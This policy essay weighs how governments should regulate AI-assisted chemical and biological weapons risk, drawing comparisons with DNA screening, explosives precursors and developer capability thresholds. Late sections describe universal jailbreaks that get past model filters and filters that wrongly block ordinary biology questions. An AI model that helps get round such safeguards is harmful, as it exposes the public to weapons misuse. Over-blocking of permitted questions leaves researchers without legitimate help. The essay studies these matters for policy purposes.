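To keep these arguments from proving too much, we can limit precaution in the ways that Gardiner and Steel propose. Governments should act before harm appears if there is a realistic route to a catastrophe and society would give up little by acting, and they should choose the least burdensome measure that works. Under this rule, schools can keep teaching chemistry, because society would lose a great deal without chemists and a single student can do only limited damage. But someone who wants to ban capable language models altogether can no longer rely on precaution.

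### New drugs and reactors

The waiting policy leads to its own odd conclusions:

1. Governments should leave a technology unrestricted until evidence shows that it causes serious harm.
2. There is no such evidence about a drug that nobody has taken or a reactor design that nobody has run.
3. So companies should be free to sell the drug and run the reactor until people get hurt.

A few people would accept this conclusion for drugs. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration, and Peltzman's estimate of what patients lose when approval delays new drugs gives that view some support. Far fewer people would let a company start an unlicensed reactor next to a city and wait to see whether it caused harm.

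A defender of waiting can answer that the United States did wait for evidence of harm before regulating drugs and nuclear reactors. Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, the year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. After that, regulators did not have to wait for each new drug to kill someone before reviewing it. Congress set up licensing for private companies' reactors in 1954, before any commercial nuclear plant was running in the country, but by then people knew from Hiroshima and laboratory accidents what radiation does to the body.

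This suggests repairing the waiting policy by counting evidence about similar technologies as evidence about the new one. That works well for drugs and reactors, but with language models, people would then disagree about what they are similar to. Most software has never killed anyone, so if a language model is like other software, governments should wait. If it is more like a technical adviser to people who want weapons, there is already some evidence of harm, because Aum Shinrikyo's trained chemists made its attacks possible. The waiting policy provides no way to choose between these comparisons. The second seems better to me only to the extent that a model's advice works, which the uplift trials measure.

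Another way to fix the waiting policy is to lower the standard of evidence, so that animal studies, engineering calculations and controlled trials can justify a restriction even if no one has been harmed. This is probably the best version of the policy, and it fits how drug regulators work. But it differs from mild precaution only in who bears the burden of proof while a trial is still running or when a trial is too small to be conclusive.

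### A treaty that bans purposes

Governments have long dealt with dual-use goods, and they seldom ban them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states that came into force in 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Under its *general purpose criterion*, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine, research or industry, and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

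The treaty allows waterworks to use chlorine to make drinking water safe, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town, as international investigators concluded that Syria's had done. Chlorine didn't have to be on a list of forbidden substances for this to apply. The criterion also covers new chemicals, so a weapon maker can't escape the treaty by inventing one.

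The wording about types and quantities lets inspectors judge purposes they can't see. If a workshop needs a few grams of a toxic substance and has a tonne, inspectors have reason to ask the owner why.

Besides restricting chemicals by purpose, the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors can visit. These lists can fall behind. Member states added one family of nerve agents only in 2019, a year after one of them was used in an attempted murder in the English city of Salisbury. But those agents were already illegal as weapons under the general purpose criterion.

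This is good support for Howard's view that the law should regulate uses, not tools. It helps less with enforcement, because inspectors can't weigh advice as they can chemicals. A student and a poisoner can send a chatbot the same question and get the same answer. An inspector who examined a copy of an open-weight model on someone's computer would learn nothing about the owner's purpose.

### Rules for people who buy explosives precursors

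Regulators monitor the sale of *explosives precursors*, ordinary chemicals that can be used to make bombs. Under European Union rules that have applied since 2021, members of the public can't buy certain chemicals above set concentrations, although countries can license buyers for some of them. Farmers and businesses can still buy what they need for their work. Sellers must check these customers and report any suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours.

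These rules target a particular form of the product and a particular kind of buyer, so they cause little trouble for most people. A determined person can still get around them by pretending to be a farmer, stealing what he needs or choosing a different weapon. But a rule can be worth having even if it only makes an attack harder and gives the police more chances to notice.

The United States has moved much more slowly. In 2007, twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed rules in 2011 and had not issued final ones more than a decade later. The bombing was enough evidence to act under any version of the waiting policy, so people who promise that governments will act once harm is proven should be less confident. Alexander expects a panicked ban after the first AI-assisted attack,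 but a long delay is also possible.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is the most relevant example, because controls on it are meant to prevent the same attacks that people fear AI could enable. A customer sends a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. *Screening* means that the supplier first compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls suppliers one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

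No publicly known attack has used synthetic DNA. The controls on it began with a demonstration in 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

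Some experts preferred to keep screening voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that industry guidelines would work better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. This worry is reasonable, but it overlooks competition between suppliers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes as a supplier who wants binding rules. Screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who can then go to a company that doesn't screen.

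In April 2024 the White House required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed its screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

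NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, sets out what changes. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and its main requirements are these:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
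- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen all orders above a short minimum length and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must approve the screening software and test it with mock attacks, where the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
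- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy covers only federally funded buyers. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. The policy still helps if suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems, but NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to screen. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

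Biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, give the new US rules on synthetic DNA moderate praise. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make misuse harder but still leave gaps because some key wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers need not take back, and about ways of altering organisms that don't require synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

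Two bills in Congress would extend the duties to suppliers who serve only private customers. One, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such a law. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available.

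AI companies are recommending a rule whose costs fall mainly on somebody else. But FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from one of the letter's organisers, also lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories. An industry that asks for rules may hope to keep out cheaper rivals, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names industry capture of regulators as a risk. Here, though, the manufacturers are asking for a requirement that many of them already meet.

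A national law would not cover foreign suppliers. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins thinks American rules might spread anyway, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would stop it 72% of the time. Attackers don't pick suppliers at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want it to be hard to find out which ones would let an order through. Their remaining goal is for legitimate customers to still get genetic material cheaply and easily,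 which is the condition in the repaired general-purpose argument.

### The repairs on a table of cases

The table scores the cases often raised in this dispute. "Specific to the hazard" means that a regulator can single out a form or use of the thing that matters much more to attackers than to others. The burden on legitimate users is what the narrowest control that would do any good would impose on them, and the worst case is the worst attack in which the thing could play a part. The scores are rough judgements. Language models get two rows because a company can withdraw its own service but not a published model.

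| Case | Substitutes | Specific to the hazard? | Control point | Reversible? | Cost to legitimate users | Worst case | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Many | No | None | No | Very high | Pandemic | Leave alone |
| Electricity | Few | No | The supplier | Yes | Very high | Pandemic | Leave alone |
| Search engines | Many | Slightly | The search company | Yes | Low for a few results, high for many | Pandemic | Mostly leave alone |
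| Chemistry textbooks | Many | Slightly | Weak | No | High | Chemical attack | Leave alone |
| Ammonium nitrate | Some | Yes, in strong forms | The sale | Yes, stocks run out | Low | Large bombing | Control sales |
| Synthetic DNA | Some | Yes, for certain sequences | The order | Mostly | Low | Pandemic | Screen orders |
| Language models run by a company | Disputed | For some requests | The company's service | Yes | Low | Pandemic | Filter requests |
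| Open-weight language models | Disputed | For some requests | Only before release | No | Disputed | Pandemic | Disputed |
| Specialised biological design tools | Few | For some tools | Access, if not yet public | Not once public | Low if limited to the riskiest | Pandemic | Control the riskiest |

Worst-case harm matters less than people tend to assume in deciding whether a material should be controlled. Synthetic DNA needs control and paper does not, although both could play a part in making a pandemic. Ammonium nitrate also deserves control, even though its worst case is far smaller than a pandemic. Worst-case harm matters more once a control is available, because it determines how much expense and inconvenience is justified.

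Reversibility doesn't determine whether something should be restricted either. Nobody can recall every chemistry textbook, but that is no reason to restrict them. Reversibility does affect timing, because a control on something that can't be recalled has to come before its release.

Most of the verdicts depend on whether there is a control point where someone can easily tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Electricity has an excellent control point, since the supplier can cut off any building, but the supplier can't tell from the current whether it is going to a weapons laboratory or a bakery. A DNA supplier can learn something about the danger from the order itself. Specificity and a control point therefore have to occur together, and when they do, the burden on legitimate users is usually low.

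Substitutes can defeat a restriction even when it has a control point. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as something close to a weapon and restricted its export. But foreign companies could write the same software and American ones were losing business, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. A different choice of cases would therefore have made substitutes look more important. Eight cases are too few to establish a good general rule, though they can expose a bad one.

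The repaired general-purpose argument fits the cases in the table well, because its new premise requires roughly the property that separates fertiliser from paper. The repaired precautionary argument gives the right answer on synthetic DNA but little guidance on ammonium nitrate, where the harm is limited and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison is enough. The waiting policy easily gives the right answer on ammonium nitrate, but it can justify DNA screening only if a laboratory demonstration counts as evidence, since there have been no known victims. Anyone who supports DNA screening has therefore already rejected the version of the waiting policy that requires observed harm.

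Biological design tools are programs trained on biological data that propose new proteins or whole genomes. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, and a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past DNA-screening software in computer tests. Nobody showed that those proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies had sent out fixes before the study appeared. Still, a tool that can weaken the best existing control is more specifically connected to the hazard than a general-purpose chatbot is. Far fewer people need such tools, so checking who uses the riskiest ones would inconvenience fewer people. But many developers publish their tools freely, and the experts who use them often work on vaccines.

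Restrictions are much less contentious for language models that a company runs itself, because the company can filter a small set of requests, correct the filter if it blocks too much, and leave everyone else alone. Filters can annoy biologists with legitimate questions, and people find ways around them, but they still let the company restrict particular uses of the model, which no one can do with paper.

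For open-weight models, people disagree first about how many substitutes exist. Someone who gives most weight to the Boston laboratory trial, where novices with only the internet did about as well as those with AI, would write "many" in the substitutes cell. Someone more impressed by Zhang and colleagues' results on written tasks, or by how much the models have improved since, would write "few". Both could be right about different models, since the open-weight models of 2023 were probably comparable to search engines.

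People also disagree about how much harm it does to delay a release, mainly because some fear dependence on a few AI companies. Regulators can intervene at release, but only once for each model, and an American release rule doesn't bind Chinese developers.

If an open-weight model gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere and delaying it would sacrifice few benefits, the case for restricting it resembles the case for screening DNA. If the help is easy to find elsewhere or a delay would sacrifice large benefits, the model should be treated more like a textbook. New trials can reduce disagreement about whether attackers can find substitutes, but not about dependence on AI companies.

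## Rules that act on evidence short of harm

A government can decide in advance what evidence would make it act, so that it neither waits for an attack nor restricts models based on a guess. It picks a test result, called a *trigger*, and a safeguard that takes effect once a model produces that result. AI companies adopted triggers for chemical and biological weapons before governments did, and lawmakers have since built on what the companies wrote.

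### How a trigger works

Setting up a trigger takes five steps:

1. Name the ability that would be dangerous, such as helping someone with a basic science education make a known weapon.
2. Choose a test of that ability and the score that counts as a warning.
3. Choose the safeguard, and build it before any model needs it.
4. Test each new model, and start the safeguard if the model reaches the score.
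5. Decide what later result would end the safeguard.

The warning score has to be lower than the dangerous score because models keep improving during testing. Suppose, for illustration, that the best models gain 3 points a month on some test and a laboratory trial takes seven months. They will have gained 21 points by the time the results come in, so the warning score should be at least 21 points below the dangerous one.

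A trigger can also win support from people who disagree about the future. People who think language models will never be much use to a weapon maker expect the safeguard never to start, so they give up almost nothing by accepting it, while those who expect dangerous models next year get a safeguard that will be ready in time. Rishi Bommasani, who had earlier co-written a defence of high evidentiary standards for highly committal policy, made a similar point with a larger group of researchers in 2025. They noted that governments already use "if-then" rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. But people who agree on a trigger can still disagree about what to do when the test result is unclear.

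### Inconclusive tests

Suppose a regulator wants a safeguard on any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The regulator could require the safeguard only when a trial has shown that much uplift, meaning that the whole 95% interval for the ratio of success rates lies above 2, or whenever a trial cannot rule out that much uplift, meaning that some of the interval lies above 2.

| Interval for the uplift ratio | "Has shown" rule | "Cannot rule out" rule |
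|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.7 | No safeguard | No safeguard |
| 0.24 to 2.62 (the Boston laboratory trial) | No safeguard | Safeguard |
| 2.2 to 5.0 | Safeguard | Safeguard |

The rules differ only when the interval includes 2. In that case, the developer must adopt the safeguard under "cannot rule out" but not under "has shown".

With a trial as imprecise as the Boston one, both rules would often lead to the wrong decision. A regulator using "cannot rule out" would impose the safeguard roughly 80% of the time on a model that gave no uplift, and one using "has shown" would fail to impose it roughly 80% of the time on a model that made novices four times as likely to succeed. With ten times as many participants, or about 1,500 people, both error rates would fall to about 5%. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the evidence is poor, as it has been so far.

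Randall's point that a milder remedy needs less evidence also applies here. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for filtering a narrow set of requests, but banning a model that millions of people use should require a standard much closer to "has shown".

### The developers' own triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company matched each level of capability with a set of protections. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

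Anthropic first used the stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It explained that its policy required them if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The protections were therefore required whenever Anthropic could not rule out that a model was close to the threshold. It had been able to rule this out for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4.

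ASL-3 has two parts. The first is a set of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of material about weapons. Anthropic wanted to prevent long, detailed help with a whole project, and especially *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that get past the safeguards repeatedly. It did not try to stop the model from giving out single facts that anyone can look up. The second part protects the model's parameters from theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. Parameters take up a lot of storage, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which gives it more time to notice a theft.

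Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold. Few laws include such a provision for reversal, though a company accountable only to itself can adopt one more easily.

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. In OpenAI's policy, a "High" rating in biology and chemistry means a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the model as High as a precaution and turned on the matching safeguards.

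OpenAI measures this help against the tools people had in 2021, and this fixed baseline makes gradual increases visible. If a company instead compared each model only with the one before, it might find that every new model made a novice just 1.3 times as likely to succeed, and never raise the alarm. After five such models, the novice would be about 3.7 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

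### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches *CB-2* if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Both classifications involve judgment. Anthropic (2026) writes on its Transparency Hub, in discussing the closely related Claude Mythos 5.1, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons. Sixteen months after Opus 4, the company was still acting on the possibility that a model had passed the threshold, because it couldn't rule that out.

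For CB-2, it relied on weaknesses that experts found when they tried to get dangerous help from the model. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with original ideas. It sometimes misdescribed research because it relied on summaries of papers, and it made scientific mistakes that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. These weaknesses are sensible reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading scientist, but a later model may not have them.

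In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, Mythos 5 might have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic instead formally kept the model below CB-2 and gave the public version, Claude Fable 5, broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone would require.

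It did the same with Opus 5.5, but gave the less capable Sonnet 5.5 only the narrower filters. The company has in effect added a step between its two thresholds. This makes sense because danger grows gradually, and with a single threshold the company would treat a model just below it as harmless.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably hadn't reached CB-2, but they had reservations about how Anthropic had decided this. The decision relied heavily on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also hadn't disclosed any outside check of this part of its assessment, although it had given other evaluators access to study different risks. A trigger that depends on three people's opinions is better than none, but it's a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe to release.

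### Policies that produce evidence

Triggers depend on test results, and companies hold most of those results. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that generate information. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

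They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason not to postpone a process rule, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making companies test and report. They propose 15 goals, which this table groups by what a government would learn from them.

| What a government would learn | Goals |
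|---|---|
| Which powerful models exist | Registration of models; basic facts and intended uses; computing power used |
| How dangerous they may be | Risk assessments by the developer; risk assessments by independent experts; plans to reduce the risks |
| What happens once people use them | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether a company could contain a problem | Security measures; shutdown procedures |
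| Whether the company's account is honest | Access to the documents; comparison with rival companies' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |
| How to judge all of this | A national AI institute |

Most of the goals depend on documents. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the record against them. But if a company must keep such records and a court can compare them with its competitors', careless work becomes expensive. If the duty covered only existing records, a company could avoid trouble by not testing, so the duty to record has to come with a duty to test.

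Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that these requirements would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. The second is that the information would lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence is supposed to work. This second reply is good, but it assumes that people interpret the evidence correctly. A legislature could pass a bad law if it mistook a high score on a virology quiz for measured uplift.

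The programme that Bommasani and his co-authors published in 2025 is surprisingly similar. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose their safety practices, and track harms after release. They would also protect outside researchers, who can be banned or sued for testing a model's safeguards. The programme is much more specific than Bommasani's earlier article, which Casper and colleagues had criticised for goals so vague that it was unclear what achieving them would mean.

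Bommasani's group speaks of giving companies incentives to test, while Casper and colleagues would require testing. Bommasani's group also puts more weight on marginal risk and on defences outside the AI industry. But people usually placed on opposite sides of the argument about evidence agree that governments should make companies disclose more now, and their main dispute is over what should follow.

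Governments can't count on companies to volunteer evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, and those from universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers counted citations, so they could not measure what businesses knew and left out, and for weapons uplift the most important evidence is unpublished test results.

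### What the laws make visible

Lawmakers have mostly chosen process rules. California's SB 53, the successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework with their thresholds for catastrophic risk, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

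New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same plan but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers give most of this information to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public. The Commission can fine a company, demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

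| Law | What it makes visible | Who sees it | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Thresholds, safeguards, risk assessments, incidents | The public for most of it, the state for incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and the state | No |
| EU AI Act | Test results, plans to reduce risk, incidents | Mostly the AI Office | Yes, in serious cases |

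None of these laws sets a figure for how much uplift is too much. GovAI reports that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three, so the industry helped shape its own regulation. This made the laws easier to pass and to obey. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published and to explain any important change within 30 days. The public benefits because the state can now enforce commitments that used to be voluntary, though only while the company keeps them in its framework.

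The cut-off by computing power is crude. Casper and colleagues defend such cut-offs for process rules, since a mistake usually leads at worst to some needless paperwork. Failing to cover a dangerous model is a more serious mistake here. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model trained on the right biological data can design viruses that infect bacteria, and models of that size can fall far below California's limit.

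Britain has funded research instead of passing a law of this kind. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will begin by trying to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly as free use of their models and computing power. The lab may make outbreaks easier to detect, but it won't tell the public much about what the companies' models can do. That is the job of the AI Security Institute, which gets another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

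### Thresholds that move

The most obvious objection to the companies' triggers is that the companies can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

The pause was the part of the policy that applied when everything else failed. A filter can start on time only if somebody has built one that works. If a model crosses a threshold and no adequate safeguard exists, a company without a duty to pause has to decide then whether to pause, with competitors close behind and a lot of money at stake.

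Anthropic's reason does have some merit, though. If one company pauses while its rivals release equally capable models without safeguards, the pause prevents little harm and the careful company loses customers and influence. This is a strong reason for a pause rule that binds every company. A company that drops its promise because no other company is bound by one also concedes that voluntary promises are not enough.

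Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. Since April, it has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they don't replace the promise to stop.

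The wording of CB-2 has changed too. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, reports that the threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Mythos 5 might well have reached the threshold as originally worded. The new wording appeared in the documents for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and in June the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

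The company tightened the biology safeguards on the public version anyway, so it would be unfair to conclude that it changed the threshold to let a model pass. People who write a threshold years ahead are also bound to word some of it badly. The danger is that nobody outside the company can tell whether a change fixes bad wording or is an excuse to let a model pass. A company could reduce this danger by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. A government could go further and require an outside body to approve any change that makes a threshold harder to reach.

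### Tests that lag and models that escape

A trigger is also only as reliable as the test for it. The Boston trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones had come out by the time its results appeared in February 2026. Companies deal with this by testing their most capable model most carefully and using the results to judge less capable ones. For example, Anthropic used only automated tests of weapons capability for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, because the model was not among its most capable. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not reached CB-2, since more capable models hadn't.

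This saves time, but an error about the best model then carries over to all the others. The ranking is also imperfect. Haiku 5.5 did better than two larger models on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it was poor at using those predictions to design anything. Slow tests are an argument for wider safety margins and "cannot rule out" rules, but a poor argument for having no trigger, because a regulator waiting for observed harm would get the evidence even later.

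Open-weight models are harder to deal with because, once they are released, the trigger has no effective measures left to start. The European Commission can order a recall, but a recall can't remove copies from private computers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw only limited progress in protecting open-weight models, while the capability gap between open and closed models had narrowed considerably.

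So for an open-weight model, the test has to come before release, and the safeguard may have to be a delay in releasing it. A trigger for closed models still gives some protection because the most capable models usually appear first as company services, but that protection lasts only until an open-weight model matches them.

The closed models' safeguards can be bypassed too. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, although they had become harder to find. It thought the large differences between systems mostly reflected how much effort companies had put into safeguards. This supports requiring safeguards by law, because it suggests that companies with weaker safeguards could improve them if they had to.

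### What filters do to biologists

Scientists who study dangerous diseases ask many of the questions that a filter has to catch. When Anthropic tested an early version of its filters in 2025, the filters cut the success rate of simulated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. That increase is an average over all users, including people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. If biologists sent 1% of all messages and every additional refusal fell on them, the filters would block 38% of their messages.

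The broader safeguards on Fable 5 were much more disruptive. They sent biology questions to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, instead of refusing them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut these interruptions by about 85% in August. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the original filters had caught everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork.

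If the revised filters still catch what they should, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier interruptions were unnecessary. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show what share of biologists' questions the filters still divert. An 85% cut could mean a fall from 20% of questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. A regulator weighing the loss to science would need the actual rates for working biologists, and could easily require companies to publish them with their test results.

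Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so the restriction most affects people developing drugs and vaccines. Anthropic addresses this by verifying users. Organisations whose research is hindered can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

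Verifying users is better than loosening or tightening the filter for everyone, but it favours large institutions over small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries. It can also fail to stop misuse. In the cases Anthropic described, the users were trained scientists who had concealed their locations, so checking that an applicant is a biologist would not have been enough.

The August revision shows that filters can be corrected quickly. Anthropic rewrote its filter's rules and retrained the filter in several weeks, whereas a legislature could take years to fix a mistake of the same size in a statute. A law keeps most of that flexibility if it requires a company to deny attackers dangerous help but lets the company design the filter.

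### Resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that limits on models should come first. Like Howard, they argue that a developer can't make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse. They think that keeping powerful models in a few hands creates a fragile system, in which a single leak or theft could undo all the protection. They would rather governments build *resilience*, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks wherever they come from. In biology, that means controls on materials, early detection of outbreaks, and faster production of vaccines and treatments.

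Much of this is persuasive. A hospital that can handle an outbreak is useful wherever the attacker's advice came from, as are the physical controls Ball wanted, and the hospital also helps in a natural epidemic. Nobody has to settle how much uplift a model gives before deciding to watch for new diseases.

Resilience also makes limits on models less valuable. In the two-period model, a 1% chance of a harm of 600 is an expected harm of 6, and a filter that halves the chance reduces expected harm by 3. If better defences had already cut the harm by 80%, to 120, the same filter would reduce expected harm by only 0.6. A very well prepared society could reasonably decide that some filters were no longer worth the annoyance to biologists.

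But the same arithmetic is a reason to start with the filter, which is most useful before the defences exist. A company can switch one on in weeks, while vaccine factories and detection networks take years to build. The British lab had only just been announced in October 2026. Resilience also helps less against chemical weapons, because many poisons act within minutes or hours, leaving no time to develop a treatment.

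RAND Corporation researchers warn that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon, Hindustan Times reports. They recommend a combination of restricting access to tools, screening materials, detecting misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that resilience deserves the larger share of funding, since it will still be useful if the fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. But the filters have to come first, and a government could set the level of preparedness at which it would let companies loosen them.
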